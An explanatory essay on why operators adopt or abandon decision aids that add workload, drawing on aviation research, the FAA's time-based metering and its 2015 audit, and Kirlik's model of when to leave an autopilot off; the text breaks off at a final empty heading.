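# Whether operators adopt complex decision aids that add to their workload

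## Decision aids, workload and the ways people stop using them

Air traffic controllers can space aircraft approaching a busy airport by keeping a fixed distance between them, such as twenty miles. They can also follow a computer that calculates when each aircraft should cross a given point and shows, beside each one, a countdown of the minutes of delay it still needs. The fixed distance is a single number to remember. The countdowns take more attention because every aircraft has its own, which changes with its speed and path, but they can match the traffic more closely to the runway's capacity.

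The countdown is an example of a decision aid, an automated tool that gives a person information, warnings or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Railways, hospitals and software companies have such tools, as do the people who now supervise AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a browser). Some aids have become an ordinary part of the job. Operators, the people who do or supervise the work, ignore others, switch them off or use them only as a formality, and carry on with an older and simpler method. An obvious possible reason is that using an aid adds work for operators who are already busy. How far does that explain why they reject some aids, and why do they adopt others that are complicated and add to their workload?

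### Advice and action

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Human Factors Design Standard* (FAA, 2003) defines decision aids as automated systems that support human decision-making, whether or not the user asked for the support. Such an aid can narrow the options to a few or suggest a preferred one. The standard also includes a ten-step scale of automation from earlier research. At the lowest step the system offers no assistance, and at the highest it acts with no human involvement. In between, it may offer a full set of options, a short list or a single suggestion. At a higher step it acts once the user approves, and higher still it acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time.

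The step from approval to veto matters because a system that waits for approval does nothing if the user doesn't respond, while one that waits only for a veto goes ahead. A tool that needs approval therefore still counts as a decision aid, since a person must decide before anything happens, though they may approve without reading. For tasks with a lot of uncertainty and risk, the FAA would stop one step lower, at suggesting a preferred option.

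The FAA recommends using decision aids to cope with information overload and speed up time-consuming activities, among other things. But the operators who would gain the most from an aid, because they are short of attention, also have the least to spare for reading it.

### Use, misuse and disuse

Much of the vocabulary for what operators do with automation comes from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), a review of theory and experiments. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or poor decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without regard to the effect on the people who must work with it, and Parasuraman and Riley thought it could lead to both misuse and disuse.

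Parasuraman and Riley described false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Even a well-engineered detector can produce mostly false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose a dangerous condition is present in one check out of a thousand, and a detector catches it every time but also goes off in one per cent of the safe checks. Over a thousand checks it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is about nine per cent. Parasuraman and Riley blamed designers who set the balance between false alarms and missed events without considering how rare the condition is.

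Why operators use automation in the first place is harder to say. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation* (2026), a set of reading notes on the paper, lists the influences that the two researchers considered: trust, workload, risk, the operator's self-confidence and "cognitive overhead", their term for the effort of deciding whether and how to use an aid. That effort can put people off an aid that would have helped them. Engagement cost is a wider term that also includes the effort of setting the aid up, reading it, checking it and correcting it. Operators tend to rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust their own skill at doing the job by hand. An expert and a beginner with the same opinion of an aid may therefore treat it quite differently, and both may be right to do so.

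Operators name high workload as a reason to automate, yet laboratory experiments that made the task harder often failed to change how much people used the automation. One possible reason is that a heavy workload makes help more valuable but leaves operators less attention to spare for the aid, so they may abandon it. High workload can also lead to misuse, in which operators keep using the aid but stop checking it. In flight-simulator experiments, participants caught over 70 per cent of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines manually. They caught far fewer when automation had taken over the task and they had other work to do, but nearly all of them when monitoring was their only job.

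Parasuraman and Riley warned that use of automation is hard to predict because these influences interact and individuals differ widely. Two of the studies they reviewed also found no relationship between people's attitudes toward automation and how much they relied on it.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a simulator study of 17 US Army aviators. Each completed four trials of about five minutes, doing four jobs at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any job to the automation whenever they liked, and on-screen prompts suggested doing so when their performance slipped. The automation was 90 per cent reliable in half the trials and 70 per cent reliable in the rest. Neither its reliability nor the aviators' ratings of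 their trust in it predicted how much they used it. The type of job did predict when they handed work over unprompted. They handed over resource management in 59 of 68 instances and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24.

A sample of seventeen people could miss a moderate link between trust and use, and five minutes may be too short to notice whether an aid is right 70% or 90% of the time. Still, the result is a reason for caution about surveys in which operators say they like a tool.

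### Two meanings of "complex"

When people say an aid failed because it was too complex, they may mean its internal complexity or its operating complexity. Internal complexity is how complicated the aid's calculation is. Operating complexity is the number of steps, settings and judgements left to the user.

A route planner on a phone searches a huge network of roads and allows for traffic, but the driver only has to type in an address and follow an arrow. A basic heart-rate alarm at a hospital bedside is much simpler, since it only compares one number with an upper and a lower limit, yet it makes more work for its user. A nurse has to choose the limits for each patient, change them as the patient's condition changes, and work out whether a particular alarm means trouble or a loose wire.

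The FAA gives the example of the original version of the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System, a US air traffic control system whose full-service and emergency levels had separate interfaces. Controllers had to learn two ways of using the mouse and two schemes of status codes. This extra work came from the interfaces, not from the difficulty of the calculations. The FAA says modes also burden users, who must remember how and when to use each one and which one is active.

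The two kinds of complexity overlap when users check an aid's output. A driver rarely checks a route planner's suggestion, since a poor route adds only ten minutes. An operator who has to answer for the result may need to check every recommendation, which takes a long time when nobody can follow the calculation. The FAA concedes that even learning when to doubt an aid "may impose an additional workload on the user".

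### Measuring workload

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's time and attention. Researchers can measure it by asking people to rate it. Ranes and colleagues interrupted their aviators from time to time with a sliding scale on the screen, and the software also recorded how long each aviator took to respond. Researchers can also time the work, or add a second task and measure how well people do it, on the assumption that attention taken up by the main task is unavailable for the second. De Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016) used both self-reports and a second task in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*. Researchers can record physiological signals too. Ranes and colleagues recorded pupil size, gaze and heart activity but left these out of their published analysis.

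These methods measure slightly different things. A rating captures how demanding the work felt, and people can feel just as stretched while getting more done. Among the aviators, each ten-per-cent increase in use of the automation was associated with a gain of about one point in task score, but no change in workload ratings. The aviators chose when to use the automation, so it may not account for all of the gain in scores. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept watching the automation even when it was working well, so the time they saved on the task may have gone into supervising it. Aviators were also more likely to accept an on-screen prompt to automate when their workload was high. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed the prompt and 15.9 when they didn't.

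Averages can also hide extra work at the hardest moments. Suppose an aid saves a pilot twenty minutes of small adjustments over a two-hour flight but adds three minutes of typing during the last ten, which were already the hardest. Total work falls by seventeen minutes, so a single rating at the end of the flight could easily be favourable.

### Clumsy automation

Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, named this pattern "clumsy automation". The name arose from the arrival of the "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replaced most of the dials. Wiener's *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989) reported a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage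 the flight.

Cockpit automation caused trouble mostly because of when it added work. A flight management computer can follow a route that the crew has typed in, which saves a lot of effort during the long cruise. Near the airport, a controller may change the route at short notice. The crew then has to look down at a keypad to enter and check the new route when they would rather be looking out of the window. Slides from GSAW (2013), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft, quote Wiener's complaint about cockpit automation that "creates bottlenecks where pilots are least able to deal with them". In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener wrote that the new cockpits needed less physical effort but much more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives, and he listed workload as something that could increase or decrease.

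The pattern also appeared in hospitals. Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, observed 22 anaesthesia procedures, most of them heart operations with a bypass machine, after the arrival of a new computer system for monitoring patients. The system created new mental and physical burdens, concentrated at the times of highest demand. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* describes how users in heart-surgery operating rooms changed both the new system and their own tasks until the two fitted together. According to the FAA, experts in other fields also adapt, using only some functions of a badly designed aid, especially when they are busy. An organisation that counts installed systems would record this partial use as full adoption.

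### Four outcomes behind one adoption figure

One controller may never use the countdowns. Another may try them for a month and switch the display off. A third may see that a thunderstorm has made the countdown for a particular flight useless, and override it. A fourth may make only nominal use of the countdowns, leaving the display on all day and acknowledging whatever needs acknowledging, but spacing the aircraft by distance exactly as before.

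Adoption figures often combine controllers who never used an aid, switched it off or overrode its advice, although these cases call for very different remedies. A controller who has never used the aid may need training or just access to it. One who switched it off has used it and probably has a complaint worth hearing. An override may be part of the aid's intended use, since the controller considered the advice and found something better. A count of overrides doesn't show whether the controller or the aid was right, so someone has to review the cases to find out. The behavioural measures that Ranes and colleagues list have the same limitation, because "intervention" includes taking manual control when the automation was accurate, and "reliance" includes leaving the automation alone when it was wrong.

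Nominal use is the hardest to detect because it looks like real use in a log. It can be either misuse or disuse, depending on what the click does. If clicking "approve" carries out the recommendation, a person who clicks without reading is relying on the aid completely, which is misuse whenever the aid doesn't deserve it. If the click only dismisses a warning, clicking without reading is disuse, because the person is ignoring the aid. Response times help somewhat, since someone who responds to a page of text in half a second can't have read it. A firmer test is to plant a plainly wrong recommendation and see who accepts it.

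Disuse is not necessarily a mistake. The term covers leaving an aid unused or underused, whether or not using it would have helped. With the detector described earlier, ten alarms in eleven are false, so an operator who has a quicker way of finding the real one loses little by ignoring the detector. Even an accurate aid may not be worth using if the work of managing it, including reading and correcting its output, outweighs its benefit. Kirlik modelled the conditions under which this happens. The operator may also know about something that never reached the computer, such as the thunderstorm. Judging a case of disuse to be a mistake requires an estimate of what would have happened if the operator had used the aid, including what they would have had to neglect to use it.

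## Air traffic controllers and time-based metering

At high altitude, one of twenty en route centers guides an airliner bound for a busy US airport. A terminal facility takes over for roughly the last sixty miles. At both facilities, traffic managers plan the overall flow while controllers talk to pilots and keep aircraft apart. When more aircraft are coming than the runways can take, the managers can either have them spaced a fixed distance apart, called miles-in-trail, or use the countdowns of time-based metering.

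### Spacing by distance and by time

For miles-in-trail, a traffic manager sets a minimum distance in miles between successive aircraft on a route, and controllers maintain it by slowing aircraft down or turning them off course temporarily. *Human Factors Integration Challenges in the Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Environment* (Nadler, 2005) describes how this spreads the same arrivals over a longer period. If the route is already crowded, a center may have to pass the restriction back to the next center upstream, which must then space the aircraft before handing them over. The manager also has to judge whether the distance is right and when to lift the restriction.

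To start metering, a traffic manager enters the rate at which the airport can accept aircraft. The software predicts when each flight will reach a metering fix, a point near the edge of the terminal airspace. It then puts the flights in order and gives each a scheduled time at the fix, so that they arrive no faster than the airport can accept them. The delay is the scheduled time minus the predicted time, so a flight predicted to reach the fix at 3:10 but scheduled for 3:14 must lose four minutes. Once a flight comes within a set distance, the software freezes its place in the order and its scheduled time, and shows both to the controller. The controller slows or turns the aircraft, aiming to get it over the fix within a minute of its scheduled time.

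NASA developed the first version of this software, the Traffic Management Advisor, and the FAA had installed it in all twenty centers by 2008. Between 2010 and 2013 the FAA upgraded it to Time Based Flow Management.

Metering should waste less of an airport's capacity than miles-in-trail, partly because managers set miles-in-trail in steps of five miles. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, so a fifteen-mile gap delivers 32 aircraft an hour and a twenty-mile gap delivers 24. If the airport can take 30 an hour from that direction, the fifteen-mile gap delivers too many and the twenty-mile gap leaves six landing slots empty. A metering schedule can deliver 30 by spacing aircraft two minutes apart. It can also allow for differences in aircraft size and performance, and keep aircraft in two well-spaced streams from reaching the runway at the same moment.

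### Extra work in one building, benefits in another

Center controllers do most of the extra work of metering, because they have to deliver every aircraft within a narrow time window. The terminal facility gets most of the benefit, since its traffic arrives in an even stream. Nadler, who visited centers, terminal facilities and towers around the country, warned that center controllers might see this as unfair. If operators weigh the effort of using an aid against its benefit, as in Kirlik's model, it matters a good deal whether they count benefits to other people.

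The people Nadler met in southern California disagreed along these lines. A traffic manager at the terminal facility said that metering gave him a steady flow and wanted it around the clock. Managers at Los Angeles Center, who supplied that flow, doubted that metering was usable in heavy traffic. They said it worked only when there were no propeller-driven aircraft, strong winds or turbulence, and did not work at all when controllers had to steer flights around thunderstorms. They also thought it would cause needless delays when there were too few aircraft.

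Changes to the plan also caused trouble. Managers at Atlanta's terminal facility might change the arrival rate almost hourly to keep the runways full. Each change made the software recalculate, and the list on the controllers' screens would "ripple" as aircraft changed places and times. A controller who had already begun slowing a flight could find that it now had a different slot. Managers therefore took the list off the screens before they changed the rate. Nadler saw a risk that managers would delay changing the rate to avoid the ripple, and so lose some of the capacity that metering was supposed to recover.

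Some of the early evidence on workload was favourable. Nadler cites a 1997 report that the tool reduced workload, although it gave few details of its methods. He also cites a 2001 simulation in which freezing the schedule farther from the airport shared the work among more controllers. But predictions made farther out put more aircraft in the wrong order, and the researchers found that such errors made controllers "quickly lose faith in the system".

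A traffic manager at Oakland Center, which didn't meter arrivals at all, relied on the software's timeline charts to fit departures into the stream heading for Los Angeles. He told Nadler that he couldn't set up that traffic as precisely without them.

### The 2015 audit

Ten years later, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation (DOT) reviewed the tool's deployment. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Deployed Controller Automation Tools* (2015) put the cost of testing and deploying these aids at over $675 million across more than 15 years. Between July 2014 and July 2015, the auditors worked at 15 facilities: seven of the twenty centers, seven of the 34 terminal facilities that had the software, and the national command center. They interviewed controllers, traffic managers and automation staff, and read the FAA's studies and safety reports. They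 picked sites with new satellite-based routes, new features or unusual operations, so the seven centers aren't a random sample.

At six of the seven centers, controllers said the tool increased their workload. Many were reluctant to rely on the delay countdown because it was erratic. For example, if a controller tells a pilot to slow down to lose four minutes and the countdown soon shows the aircraft two minutes late, the controller has to call the pilot again and undo part of the first instruction. Controllers told the auditors that using the countdown meant more talking to pilots and more work overall.

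Some controllers also had to use both methods at once. A controller feeding several facilities might deliver one stream of aircraft by time and the others by miles, and had to keep a different rule in mind for each. Most facilities metered only at peak arrival times, so controllers had this extra work when they were busiest. Wiener had called this pattern "clumsy automation" in the cockpit.

In bad weather, staff either switched the tool off or ignored its times, because the times were no longer accurate. Some facilities decided whether to use metering at all based on the weather. Airports have the least spare capacity during storms, so the tool went unused on some of the days when a good schedule would have helped most.

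Controllers had also filed at least 54 reports about problems with metering between January 2012 and December 2013, through a confidential safety reporting scheme. In two cases they wrote that switching from miles to time as traffic built up had made the job more complicated and distracting, and that aircraft had come closer together than the rules allow. The DOT Office of Inspector General didn't compare the number of reports with the hours of metering or with reports about miles-in-trail, so the reports can't show which method is safer.

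### Was workload the reason?

The audit contains at least four other explanations for the patchy use of metering. The countdown was unreliable. The FAA had never run a national training programme, so controllers and managers learned by watching colleagues or taught themselves. Use of the original tool was optional, and the FAA had issued no clear guidance on when to use its successor. Finally, neighbouring centers often didn't take part, although metering works best when they start spacing aircraft early. Oakland, for instance, couldn't rely on the Los Angeles, Salt Lake City or Seattle centers to help with its arrivals.

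Workload alone is a poor explanation for why facilities differed in their use of time-based metering. Controllers at nearly every center complained about workload, yet the DOT Office of Inspector General described use as "fragmented and inconsistent" from one facility to the next. The extra work might have been far greater at some centers than at others, but the auditors didn't publish workload measurements or hours of use for each site.

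Policy and staffing explain the differences more easily because they varied between facilities. At three of the facilities the auditors visited, the system was running but nobody was assigned to manage it. Each facility also decided when, or whether, to install new versions of the software, and had to adapt the software to its own airspace with little guidance. Oakland had struggled to adapt it for arrivals at San Francisco, and the FAA had not found a solution despite requests for help.

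The other explanations also account for some of the workload. When the countdown is unsteady, controllers make extra calls to pilots. When a neighbour doesn't meter, a controller has to work with two methods. A controller without training presumably takes longer to decide whether a strange number is a mistake. Fixing the countdown might therefore remove much of the workload without simplifying the tool. Some would remain even if everything worked, because meeting a set time for each aircraft takes more adjustment than keeping a gap between them.

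Interviews can't separate these causes. A controller who distrusts the countdown and also finds it tiresome might mention only one of these complaints and sincerely believe it was the decisive one. A better test would record how often the same controllers metered before and after a repair to the countdown, or compare how often controllers metered at centers with the same software but different training. It is also unsurprising that an audit of the FAA's management found many management failures, since missing policies and courses are easier to find in the paperwork than the effort of reading a countdown.

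The best evidence for the tool comes from Houston, where facilities had extra help fitting the software to their airspace and to new routes designed for smooth descents. Aircraft that reach the terminal area properly spaced can often descend smoothly, which burns less fuel than levelling off at one altitude after another. MITRE, a non-profit research company that works for the FAA, expected the changes to save airlines $6.1 million a year in fuel, mainly through the better descents. That estimate was near the bottom of its earlier forecast of $5.8 million to $16.7 million. MITRE also found that metering might be adding to delays and did not count their cost, so the net benefit could be smaller.

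The Houston result suggests that support matters, but Houston received the technical help and the new routes together, so the help alone may not explain the result. The savings also do not show that its controllers found metering less work. In its reply to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the FAA defended the tool by arguing that controllers without it would use miles-in-trail more often and cause more delay by putting aircraft into holding patterns.

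### Following recommendations that may be wrong

Unlike an audit, an experiment can vary reliability, training and workload separately. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, FAA researchers Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) did this with a different traffic management task, steering departing flights around storms. Their participants were 16 volunteers from the FAA's technical center who had never used such tools. In each of ten rounds, participants had four minutes to reroute five flights, choosing from six open routes for each flight.

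Every route had a score. It lost 8.1 points for each point of storm severity, 7.4 for each minute of delay, 14 for each aircraft already expected on the route in the participant's own airspace, and 9 for each one in the neighbour's. To see a route's details, participants had to select it and wait three seconds. The researchers added this wait partly to discourage people from checking everything.

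In eight of the ten rounds, an aid recommended either one route or three and immediately showed the details of those routes. When the aid recommended one route per flight in a high-reliability round, it picked the best route for four of the five flights and the second best for the other. In a low-reliability round, it picked only second- and third-best routes. Participants also had to report overcrowded sectors and sort incoming messages. There were four of each in the easy rounds and ten of each in the busy ones. Half the participants saw three extra slides explaining when the aid's recommendations would be good.

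Participants chose worse routes when they were busy and when the aid was less reliable, and did worst when both were true. Woroch and colleagues think that people with time to spare could check the alternatives and make up for poor advice, while busy people couldn't. The extra training made no difference in the easy rounds, but the trained group chose better routes in the busy rounds. The trained participants also said they relied on the aid more when it was reliable. The others reported about the same reliance either way, presumably because they couldn't tell when the aid was reliable. These effects were modest, since the average scores for each round all fell between 3,950 and 4,300 points.

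When the aid was reliable, a single recommendation led to better choices than three. The researchers also suggest offering several options when an aid is less reliable, but their evidence for this is weak because the difference in those rounds was not statistically significant.

Participants' accounts of their own behaviour were somewhat inconsistent. At the end of the session, they rated their likelihood of taking a recommendation at 6.63 out of 10 when busy and 4.75 when not. But their reliance ratings after each flight averaged 5.16 in the busy rounds and 5.14 in the easy ones. Woroch and colleagues report this gap as statistically significant, but it is far too small to matter in practice. The participants may have believed that they leaned on the aid under pressure more than they did. Auditors who ask controllers why they stopped using a tool depend on the same kind of recollection.

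The results fit the complaints about metering well. Controllers saw an unreliable countdown at peak times, when they had the least opportunity to check it, and nobody had systematically taught them when to trust it. If three slides helped the novices, the lack of national training may have been an obstacle for controllers.

The experiment can't show whether people would have adopted the aid, because the novices who used it couldn't switch it off. The researchers chose this deliberately, since users who lose trust in a tool may abandon it and never discover that it has improved. The novices also had no old method to go back to. Woroch and colleagues expected experienced traffic managers to return quickly to their usual solutions if the aid took much longer or needed more steps, but the experiment didn't test this.

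### Three tools for the last sixty miles

Metering delivers aircraft to the edge of the terminal airspace in an orderly flow, but that flow can break down before the runway. At four of the seven terminal facilities that the DOT Office of Inspector General visited, controllers complained that aircraft on the new smooth descents were bunching together, and they blamed the centers for leaving too little space. Because the controllers had no sequencing tool of their own, they had to turn aircraft off the efficient routes to keep them apart, which lost the savings the routes were meant to bring.

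The FAA had already tried twice to give controllers a tool. In 1999 it began deploying the passive Final Approach Spacing Tool alongside the first metering software, but never finished. The technology was immature and hard to adapt to each site. The inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, both concluded that the difficulty of getting controllers to accept and use the tool was a key barrier.

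The second tool, the Relative Position Indicator, took 11 years and $7.5 million before work stopped in 2013. The FAA had designed it for busy airports, then decided that it did not meet the needs of controllers there. It also lacked features to account for weather. At Seattle, the demonstration site, the FAA introduced new curved approaches without the tool, which was meant to help controllers fit them among ordinary straight ones. Fewer than one per cent of the arriving aircraft that could have flown the new approaches did so.

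Neither case clearly shows operators rejecting an aid that worked. Controller acceptance was one of several problems with the Final Approach Spacing Tool, and the FAA itself gave up on the Relative Position Indicator.

The third tool, Terminal Sequencing and Spacing, extends the metering schedule to the runway. The FAA developed it with NASA and planned to start deploying it in 2018, then in 2019. A representative of the controllers' union warned the auditors that acceptance might again be difficult. The FAA's slides for industry, *4th TBO Industry Day* (2022), listed the tool as "on hold" in both of the regions where it appeared, the Northwest and the Southwest. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Modernization* (2023), FAA officials said in March 2023 that they had deferred it and had not set a new date. Because the tool had not been deployed, the delay is not evidence of whether controllers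 would have used it.

### Metering since the audit

The FAA began to address some of the complaints during the audit. By August 2015, over 4,300 controllers had taken new training on its plans for the tool, including a video in which managers and the controllers' union endorsed it. More than 80 traffic managers had completed a seven-day course in running the system. The FAA also moved the target date for its policy on when to use metering from June to 10 December 2015. The policy was to define who did what, how facilities should coordinate, and how the tool should support the new routes.

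Seven years later, the FAA's *2022 Focus Five*, a list of its priorities for efficiency, conceded that the benefits and drawbacks of metering still "are not adequately measured and compared" across sites, and promised new dashboards to track use. It also reported that traffic had nearly recovered from the pandemic while use of miles-in-trail remained at two-thirds of its earlier level. Metering may account for some of that drop, but the FAA gave part of the credit to staff who had worked to remove unnecessary restrictions, and it offered no comparable figure for metering.

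More facilities became able to meter together. The FAA's slides from September 2022 show centers around Denver helping to space its arrivals from farther away, and similar arrangements between neighboring centers for Atlanta and Charlotte. Oakland, which had once used only the timeline charts and later couldn't count on its neighbors, could now schedule departures directly into the Los Angeles system, and its staff were training to meter flights bound for Las Vegas. These arrangements address one of the audit's main complaints, although a connection between two centers doesn't show how often controllers follow the times it provides.

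The FAA had also developed a way to check compliance with the schedule. Its analysts compare each flight's actual time over the metering fix with its scheduled time, and count the flight as compliant if the two are within 90 seconds. This could help to expose nominal use of the countdowns, but it wouldn't catch every case, because a flight that needs no delay can arrive on time without the controller doing anything. A fairer test would look only at flights that needed several minutes of delay.

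Metering was one part of NextGen, the FAA's programme to modernise air traffic control, which began in 2003. *Observations and Lessons Learned From OIG Reviews* (2025), the inspector general's September 2025 review of the whole programme, concluded that the FAA had delivered a "delayed, over budget, and less transformational NextGen than originally planned" (quoted in AVweb's *NextGen Program Falls Significantly Short Report Finds*). The review estimated that only 16 per cent of the promised benefits had appeared by late 2024, according to FLYING's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push*. The FAA was more hopeful, forecasting $36 billion to $63 billion in benefits by 2040, for $15 billion spent so far, as Gilbert reports in *DOT OIG Report Highlights FAA's Hits and Misses on NextGen ATC Upgrade*. When the review came out, the government was replacing NextGen with a new modernisation programme.

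The 16 per cent covers satellite navigation, digital messages and much else besides metering, so it doesn't show how far controllers' reluctance held the programme back. Many of the missing benefits depended on equipment that arrived late. GAO found delays in all five of the automation systems it examined, including a 15-month delay to an upgrade of the metering software. It attributed many of the programme's missed dates to the pandemic, when the FAA restricted travel, testing and training.

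## Kirlik's model of when to leave an aid switched off

Controllers who complained about the fluctuating delay countdown had concluded that it took more effort than it saved, but nobody measured whether they were right. Alex Kirlik, an engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already found a way to make that comparison for a simpler piece of automation, the autopilot in a helicopter simulation. In *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, Kirlik (1993) argued that managing an aid can be so much work that a skilled operator does better without it, even if the aid works as designed. An earlier report of the same title (Kirlik, 1991) described the experiment and the mathematics.

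### A helicopter and a text editor

In each half-hour session, participants flew a scout helicopter over 100 square miles of simulated, partly forested terrain, scoring points for collecting cargo and engaging enemy craft. They also controlled four other helicopters by typing commands into a text editor. Most commands were routine, such as an order to load cargo. A few dealt with emergencies, and participants who were slow to type these were more likely to lose a helicopter for the rest of the session.

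Participants could fly the scout with a joystick or leave it to the autopilot. To engage the autopilot, they moved a cursor to a destination on a map and pressed a button, which took five to ten seconds. The autopilot then steered around the trees, but its top speed was 75 per cent of the top speed by hand, and it burned more fuel. Switching it off took about a second. If nobody was flying, the scout coasted to a stop without losing height, so a participant who looked away to type lost time but didn't crash.

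The experimenters expected participants to engage the autopilot before typing and go back to the joystick afterwards. That would have kept the scout moving while they typed and let it fly at full speed the rest of the time. None of the five participants who worked alone did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one almost never. The other two used both the autopilot and the joystick, but they were no more likely to have the autopilot on while typing than at other times.

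Typing a command took 5 to 15 seconds, so engaging the autopilot could take from a third to twice as long as the typing. Kirlik compared this with writing a computer program to multiply 28 by 34. The computer would calculate the answer almost instantly, but writing the program would take longer than doing the multiplication by hand.

### What a well-adapted operator would do

Kirlik then worked out how an operator who had fully adapted to the task would use the autopilot. His model has six parameters. Three describe the task: how long a typing session lasts, how much time passes between sessions, and how large the penalty is for delaying one. The other three describe the aid: how long it takes to engage, how long it takes to disengage, and how well it flies compared with the operator.

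The model is a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a system that moves between states, in which the best action depends only on the current state. It has four states, because the scout is under either manual or automatic control and a command either does or doesn't need typing. In each state the operator chooses manual or automatic control. The scout earns one point a second under the autopilot and M points a second by hand. It earns nothing while the operator is engaging the autopilot, or typing with the autopilot off. If a command is waiting while the operator engages the autopilot, the operator loses P points for each second of delay. Two choices in each of four states give sixteen possible policies, and Kirlik used a standard algorithm to find the one that earned the most in the long run.

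He set the average typing session at 10 seconds, the average gap between sessions at 40 seconds, and the time to disengage at one second. He then ran a sensitivity analysis, varying the other three parameters to see how much the best policy depended on each.

With Kirlik's values, it's possible to work out the main results by hand. An operator who always flies manually earns 40M points in every 50 seconds, or 0.8M points a second. One who always uses the autopilot earns one point a second. One who uses the autopilot only for typing, as the designers intended, earns on average

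(40M + 10 − PT) / (51 + T) points a second,

where T is the time it takes to engage the autopilot. The top line adds the points from flying by hand to the ten that the autopilot earns during the typing, then subtracts the penalty for making the typing wait. The bottom line is the length of one full cycle, including the second it takes to disengage.

A pilot who earns 1.4 points a second while flying by hand, with no penalty for delay, would earn 1.12 points a second overall without the autopilot. If the autopilot takes one second to engage, switching it on to type would raise this to 1.27. If it takes eight seconds, which was about the average in the experiment, the pilot would earn just under 1.12 and so gain nothing by using it. Kirlik calculated that adding six seconds to a one-second engagement time would reduce this pilot's points by about 15 per cent.

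Switching earns much less when delay is penalised. At a penalty of five points a second and an engagement time of eight seconds, the same pilot would earn only 0.44 points a second by switching. Kirlik found that, at that penalty, switching was the best policy only if the autopilot took a second or less to engage. Otherwise, the best policy was to stay in one mode. Always flying by hand earns more than always using the autopilot only if the pilot is over 25 per cent better than the autopilot, because a pilot who flies by hand earns nothing while typing.

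The length of each typing session also matters, although Kirlik kept it fixed. If sessions lasted 30 seconds and delay carried no penalty, the pilot in the example would earn 0.8 points a second by hand, 1 with the autopilot and about 1.09 by switching, even with an eight-second engagement time. The autopilot would then be worth using as its designers intended.

### Were the participants right?

Kirlik concluded that three of the five participants may well have acted appropriately, because they stayed almost entirely in one mode. The other two may have switched modes because the map cursor was too coarse to place a destination close enough to a piece of cargo. Informal observation suggested that participants took over by hand when they needed to fly precisely.

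The penalty for delay is the weakest number in the model, and Kirlik acknowledged that he couldn't measure it precisely. He also built the model after seeing what the participants did, so a good fit to their behavior is weaker evidence for the model. But his conclusion doesn't depend much on the penalty. Even with no penalty, if the aid takes eight seconds to engage, switching is the best policy only for pilots within a narrow range of skill, and the gain is tiny.

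It is less clear whether each participant chose the right mode to stay in. Two relied on the autopilot and one flew by hand. Flying by hand was the right choice only for a participant who flew more than 25 per cent better than the autopilot, and Kirlik didn't report how each participant's flying compared with the autopilot's. Habit could also explain why they stayed in one mode. In an experiment by Lee and Moray, participants who ran a simulated orange juice plant rarely switched a subsystem between manual and automatic control during a session, even after it failed.

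Kirlik assumed that long practice tends to bring skilled behaviour into line with what a task rewards, so the calculated best policy is a useful first guess at what experienced operators will do. He didn't claim that they solve equations in their heads. His participants were university students without extensive training, so they may not have had enough practice for the assumption to apply to them. The argument about design doesn't depend on that assumption, because training can't fix an aid that wouldn't help even an operator who used it perfectly.

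### A simplified version

Kirlik's autopilot flew the scout instead of giving advice, and the model includes no time for checking its work. Checking is often the largest cost of a decision aid. The following inequality is only an illustration, and much cruder than Kirlik's model, but it includes that cost. An aid is worth using if

set-up time + checking time + (chance of rework × time for rework) < time to do the job by hand.

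Suppose a job takes 40 seconds by hand. The aid takes 10 seconds to set up, and its answer takes 15 seconds to check. One answer in five is wrong, and correcting it takes 40 seconds. The expected total is 10 + 15 + 8 = 33 seconds, so the aid saves seven seconds. If half the answers are wrong, the total rises to 10 + 15 + 20 = 45 seconds, and the operator should do the job by hand. The two methods take equally long when 37.5 per cent of answers are wrong, so an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time is still slower than working by hand.

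An aid that saves time overall may not be worth using if it adds work at a busy moment, a problem Wiener called "clumsy automation." Suppose the operator has to set up the aid and check its answer during a rush, but could leave the manual job or any rework until things calm down. If a second during the rush counts as two quiet seconds, using the aid takes the equivalent of 2 × 25 + 8 = 58 quiet seconds, against 40 for the manual job. The aid saved seven seconds when all seconds counted equally, but it stops being worthwhile once a second during the rush counts as more than about 1.3 quiet seconds.

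Timing can also favor the aid. If the operator can set up and check the aid beforehand, but the manual job and any rework would fall in the rush, using the aid takes the equivalent of 25 + 2 × 8 = 41 quiet seconds, compared with 80 for the manual job. The operator would use the aid even if half its answers were wrong, because the total would be 65. This is one reason to type a flight's route into the computer before take-off.

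The inequality also shows why an operator might use an aid without checking it. Skipping the check saves 15 seconds immediately, and if someone else has to deal with the mistakes, the operator may never spend time on rework either. The job then takes the operator ten seconds instead of 40. If checking an aid's output properly takes too long, some operators may therefore abandon the aid and others may approve whatever it produces.

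Real operators can also use an aid's answer without fully accepting it. *Automation reliability and decision strategy* modelled several strategies people can use to search for information with an unreliable aid, and found that it makes sense to change strategy as the aid's reliability changes. An operator might, for instance, use a doubtful recommendation only to decide where to look first.

### When disuse is a mistake

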